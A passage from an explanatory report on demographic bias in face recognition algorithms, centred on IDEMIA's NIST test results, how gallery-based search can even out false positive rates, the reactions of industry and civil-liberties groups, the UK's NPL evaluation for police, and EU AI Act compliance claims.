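| Average distance from geometric mean (log10) | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.52 | 0.22 |

For A, the geometric mean is the fourth root of 10, or about 1.8, so the ratio is 10 ÷ 1.8, or 5.6. For B, the geometric mean is the fourth root of 1,000, or about 5.6, so the ratio falls to 1.8. B also scores better on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The two algorithms score the same on the other two measures.

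B can be called fairer despite making more false matches because NIST compares algorithms at the same overall FMR. Suppose the four groups are the same size and each algorithm's rates are scaled proportionally until they average three per 100,000. A's worst-treated group then has a rate of about 9.2 per 100,000, while B's three worst-treated groups have about 3.9 each. A concentrates its errors on one group, and the ratios to the mean reflect this. The worst-to-best ratio is still useful because it also shows when one group gets much better treatment than the rest.

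The international ISO/IEC (2024) testing standard covers both the worst-to-geometric-mean ratio and the Gini coefficient for comparisons of more than two groups. However, Sanon (2026) reports in *Certifying fairness in face recognition* that research by the testing company Fime and academic partners found that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias.

Companies can therefore claim to lead on different measures at the same time. Paravision's *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind* claims the lowest worst-case FMR in the world as of June 2023, "by a substantial margin". Worst-case FMR is the false match rate for the group with the highest rate. IDEMIA's claim was about how even the rates are across groups, and an algorithm can have the lowest worst-case FMR without having the most even rates.

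NIST's table also doesn't include Wired's comparison of Black and white women in American mugshots. It gives the ratio of women's FMR to men's, and of East Africans' to East Europeans'. A good ranking in this table is evidence that IDEMIA reduced its gaps between regions of birth. Checking whether the gap from 2019 has closed would require running the mugshot comparison again on a current IDEMIA algorithm.

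Reporting on NIST's September 2026 update, Singal described the demographic disparities across the 1:1 track as persistent, even as the lead in accuracy passed from one developer to another.

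## One-to-many tests: even false positive rates and IDEMIA's fairness claims

IDEMIA's false positive rates varied far less between demographic groups in its 1:N software than in its 1:1 software. NISTIR 8280, the December 2019 study of demographic differences, listed IDEMIA among six developers whose 1:N algorithms had "undetectable" differences in false positives between groups. The others were NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and RealNetworks. The report was the first published study to cover demographic differences in 1:N search.

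Such differences matter because a false positive in a 1:N search can put the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny, as Grother said in NIST's announcement.

### The three mugshot searches

NIST ran three experiments on American mugshots of people aged 20 to 40, each meant to isolate the effect of either race or sex.

| Gallery | People enrolled | Searches for people not enrolled |
|---|---|---|
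| Black men and white men | 800,000 of each | 100,000 of each |
| White men and white women | 800,000 of each | 100,000 of each |
| Black men and Black women | 500,000 of each | 100,000 of each |

It also ran about 100,000 searches per group for people who were in the gallery, using photos taken up to five years after the enrolled ones. The equal numbers removed a possible distortion, since a group that makes up most of a gallery also supplies most of the lookalikes.

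As in its 1:1 charts, NIST calibrated each algorithm's thresholds on white men, this time to produce FPIRs such as 0.003. It calls the choice of white men arbitrary. At these thresholds, many algorithms had an FPIR about ten times as high for Black women as for Black men. But idemia_4, which IDEMIA submitted in June 2018, had similar FPIRs for men and women and for Black and white people.

An "undetectable" difference could still be a small one. At an FPIR of 0.003, 100,000 searches produce about 300 false positives. A rate ten times higher in another group would add 2,700 more, which would be obvious, but a rate 10% higher would add only 30, which could easily be chance. In the body of the study, Grother and colleagues describe idemia_4's shifts between groups more cautiously, as "much smaller" than usual.

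They also charted the median scores that idemia_5 gave to strangers in galleries of 1.6 million and 12 million people. The scores were similar for Asian, Black and white men and women, while those from a rival algorithm, ntechlab_6, varied by group. This is weaker evidence than idemia_4's error rates, because false positives come from unusually high scores and a median describes typical ones.

The error-rate experiments covered only young Black and white adults. Children and old people had higher false match rates in 1:1 tests, but these experiments could not show whether IDEMIA's 1:N software had the same problem.

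### How a search can even out the scores

Grother and colleagues point to the gallery as an explanation for idemia_4's even false positive rates, since a 1:N algorithm can use it to reduce demographic differences and a 1:1 algorithm doesn't have one. The even rates aren't simply the result of IDEMIA repairing its software after the bad 1:1 results, because it submitted idemia_4 four months before the first of the two 1:1 algorithms in Wired's report.

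In the simplest kind of search, the software compares the photo with each of the N enrolled faces separately. The chance of a false positive is then roughly N times the chance in one comparison, so:

FMR = FPIR ÷ N

An agency that wants an FPIR of 1% with a gallery of one million therefore needs an FMR of one in 100 million. In this model, a tenfold gap between groups in FMR produces a tenfold gap in FPIR. False positives also increase with the size of the gallery. At an FMR of one in 100 million, the FPIR would be 1.6% with 1.6 million people enrolled and roughly 12% with 12 million.

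The six developers' algorithms do not fit the model, because their FPIR stayed about the same whatever the gallery's size. Separate comparisons against a fixed threshold could not produce that result. The software probably adjusts its scores according to the other faces it finds.

One way to do this is to measure how far the best candidate's score is above the scores of the next candidates. In this invented example, strangers in group A tend to get higher scores than strangers in group B.

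| Person searched for | Best score | Average of next 50 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, not enrolled | 70 | 66 | 4 |
| Group B, not enrolled | 55 | 51 | 4 |
| Group A, enrolled | 84 | 66 | 18 |
| Group B, enrolled | 84 | 51 | 33 |

A threshold of 60 on the best score gives a false positive for group A but not for group B. Requiring a lead of 10 gives no false positives and still finds both enrolled people. Enrolling more people would raise both the best stranger's score and the next 50 scores, so the lead would change little. A 1:1 comparison produces only one score, so it has no lead to measure.

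NIST does not say that IDEMIA's software works this way. Grother and colleagues write only that IDEMIA "publicly described how this was achieved", and cite a talk by IDEMIA's Stéphane Gentric. The programme of NIST's *International Face Performance Conference* (2018) lists the talk for 29 November in a session on testing and standards, with its title still to be announced.

Elsewhere in the study, Grother and colleagues cite the same talk for a different idea, altering the cost function, the formula that scores a neural network's mistakes during training. A developer could change it to penalise uneven errors. But better training should also help in 1:1 comparisons, and IDEMIA's 1:1 algorithms from the same period still had the gap. Training alone therefore probably does not explain the 1:N result, unless IDEMIA trained its 1:1 and 1:N algorithms differently.

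### What evenness costs

An adjustment that makes false matches rarer in one group could also make true matches harder to find. If the required lead in the example rose from 10 to 20, the software would miss the enrolled person from group A but still find the one from group B, although both scored 84.

NIST's results contain a hint of such a tradeoff. Most 1:N algorithms missed Black men less often than white men, but Grother and colleagues list exceptions from seven developers. Three of them, IDEMIA, Aware and Tevian, are also among the six developers with even false positive rates. Evening out the scores may have removed Black men's usual advantage, which would explain the overlap. This is only an inference, since NIST did not look for the cause and the other four developers are not among the six.

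IDEMIA's overall miss rates were also unimpressive. On NIST's charts for searches without a threshold, idemia_4's miss rates range from roughly 0.5% to 2%. Those of imperial_000, which had the usual gap for Black women, range from roughly 0.2% to 0.5%. But imperial_000 was 14 months newer, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from evening out the scores.

NEC's algorithm is the best evidence that an algorithm can have even false positive rates without losing much accuracy. Grother and colleagues described NEC-3 as, on many measures, the most accurate algorithm they had evaluated, and its false positive rates were also even. ITIF gives NEC-3's miss rate as 0.26% at one false positive per 1,000 searches.

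Price (2019), in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, repeated NIST's statement that the most equitable 1:N algorithms "also rank among the most accurate". That was true of NEC-3 but not of IDEMIA's idemia_5, which had the highest miss rate on mugshots of the eight algorithms NIST compared in September 2019. IDEMIA ranked first for accuracy in 2021 with a later algorithm, to which the 2019 findings on even false positive rates may not apply.

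Evenness also helps less in police investigations than in automatic checks. If a detective asks for 50 candidates with no threshold, subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the order unchanged. Grother and colleagues call false positive differences "immaterial" in this case, because the software returns 50 faces for every person searched.

They add that if the algorithm were uneven, examiners who can see the scores would see higher ones for Black women, and that this might influence them over time. An earlier study of fingerprint examiners found little evidence that scores had such an effect, but it did find that examiners were more likely to miss the right candidate when it was far down the list.

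### How the industry and its critics used the finding

Trade groups quickly used the finding to argue against bans on face recognition. Biometric Update's *Biometrics group comes out swinging after NIST face scan report* says the International Biometrics + Identity Association (IBIA) seized on the study, and that the sentence about "undetectable" differences particularly caught the industry's attention. According to Identity Week's *IBIA new NIST report on face recognition a game changer*, the association said the best algorithms had "virtually undetectable" demographic differences and were 20 times more accurate than the most skilled groups of people.

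The Security Industry Association (2020) pointed out that the six developers included current suppliers to the FBI and US Customs and Border Protection. That is relevant to buyers, but NIST had tested prototypes, not the systems those agencies used.

ITIF went further and wrote that the most accurate 1:N algorithms had undetectable differences, but its endnotes undercut this. Of the six developers with even false positive rates, only NEC is represented among the ten algorithms the endnotes list as analysed. The ten also include ntechlab_6, which NIST used to illustrate uneven scores. ITIF itself reported that at least six of the most accurate algorithms gave Black men more false positives than white men at one threshold and fewer at another.

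Civil liberties groups focused on the majority of algorithms. Lauren Chambers of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts wrote on the blog Privacy SOS that most algorithms falsely matched Black women 10 to 100 times as often as white men, and called for a pause in government use of the technology. She described it as unready "across the board" and did not mention the six exceptions. She mentioned IDEMIA only as a company that, unlike Amazon, had submitted its software for testing.

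The World Privacy Forum's *NIST report documents undeniable demographic effects in face recognition systems* (2019) called for a neutral international body to assess these effects. Joy Buolamwini, known for her research on bias in face analysis, called the NIST study "a comprehensive rebuttal" of claims that the industry had overcome bias, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*.

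Chambers also objected that NIST used standardised photos, whereas police often search with surveillance images. This objection does apply to IDEMIA. ITIF calculated that NEC-3 would produce 13 false positives and 33 misses in about 25,000 searches by San Diego police, but it assumed that half the people were in the database and that the images were as good as NIST's. NIST's 1:N experiments used only mugshots, so they do not show how evenly the errors would be spread across demographic groups with surveillance images.

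### A test for British police

Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national measurement institute, has since tested a newer IDEMIA algorithm for the Home Office, which plans to use it in a national police face matching service. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) describes searches with photos of 401 volunteers, aged 12 to 76, from acting agencies and the police cadets. The gallery held about 180,000 custody images, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

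The algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches for enrolled people. With the threshold anywhere between 3052 and 3981, it also returned nobody in the 3,914 searches for people who were not enrolled, so it made no errors for any group. NPL excluded comparisons between one pair of identical twins from the false positive results because they scored as high as two photos of the same person.

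NPL also used thresholds that were too low or too high, to see where differences might appear. The low threshold gave false positives in 5% of searches overall, and the high one gave misses in 5%.

| Group | False positives at threshold 2010 | Misses at threshold 7727 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| Asian men | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Black women | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| Black men | 3.6% | 4.7% |
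| White women | 3.2% | 5.7% |
| White men | 3.8% | 4.0% |

Black women had the highest rates of both false positives and misses. The differences in false positive rates between these six groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068), but Black women had a significantly higher miss rate than Black men. False positive rates differed significantly by age, ranging from 2.8% for people aged 42 and over to 8.2% for people in their twenties.

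The perfect result is good evidence that IDEMIA's algorithm works well on clear photos, but the test was too small to rule out rare errors. Sixty of the volunteers were Black women, who would account for roughly 590 of the searches for people not enrolled. Even if all 590 were independent, an algorithm with a true FPIR of one in 500 would have had about a 30% chance of producing no false positives.

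Real searches will also be harder, because police will submit images from CCTV, doorbells and social media. NPL's photos were generally good, although some people wore hats or sunglasses. Poor photos lower the scores of true matches, so a threshold of 3500 might then cause misses, and the results at 7727 suggest that these could be most common for Black women.

The existing Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photos, about a hundred times as many as NPL's gallery. If the new algorithm still has the property NIST found in 2019, the larger gallery should add few false positives. NPL did not test this by varying the gallery size.

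The results will depend heavily on the threshold the police choose. Without one, every search for someone not in the database returns innocent people, who could become suspects because of someone else's photo. NPL simulated such searches, with equal numbers for each of the six groups. Black women made up 19% of the top candidates and white men 12%, when an even split would have given each group about 17%. At the low threshold of 2010, the shares were 29% and 8%.

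Police have already resisted a stricter setting on their current system, which uses an algorithm from the German company Cognitec. DIGIT reported that, at the setting NPL examined, the system's false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to keep a setup they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate one produced fewer potential suspects.

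The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the IDEMIA test says that NPL's evidence will inform the recommended settings and that trained operators, not the algorithm, will make the decisions. It also allows for the police changing the settings later. Operational testing was due to begin in early 2026, according to the Home Office's *Summary* of the Cognitec test.

### The 2026 claim about AI regulation

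In August 2026, alongside its new accuracy rankings, IDEMIA Public Security claimed to be in the "top tier" for fairness in FPIR. It said this ensured users could be confident "they comply with the most demanding AI regulations in the world". It did not give the error rates, the groups compared or the cutoff for the top tier. The summary measures on NIST's demographics page are drafts for 1:1 algorithms, so readers cannot use them to check the claim.

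IDEMIA did not name the regulations, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is an obvious candidate. The Act classes remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for wanted people, as high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Agencies that use the systems must, among other things, assign competent people to oversee them and keep logs. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights.

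False positive rates that are even across groups would help a supplier show that it had dealt with one risk. But the Act sets no maximum gap between groups, and no NIST result can show that an agency has trained its staff or kept its logs. The Act also bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions, however fair the software is.

As passed, the Act applied most of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026, eleven days before IDEMIA's announcement. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Whatever the date, a customer would still have to check its own system with the threshold and photos it uses.
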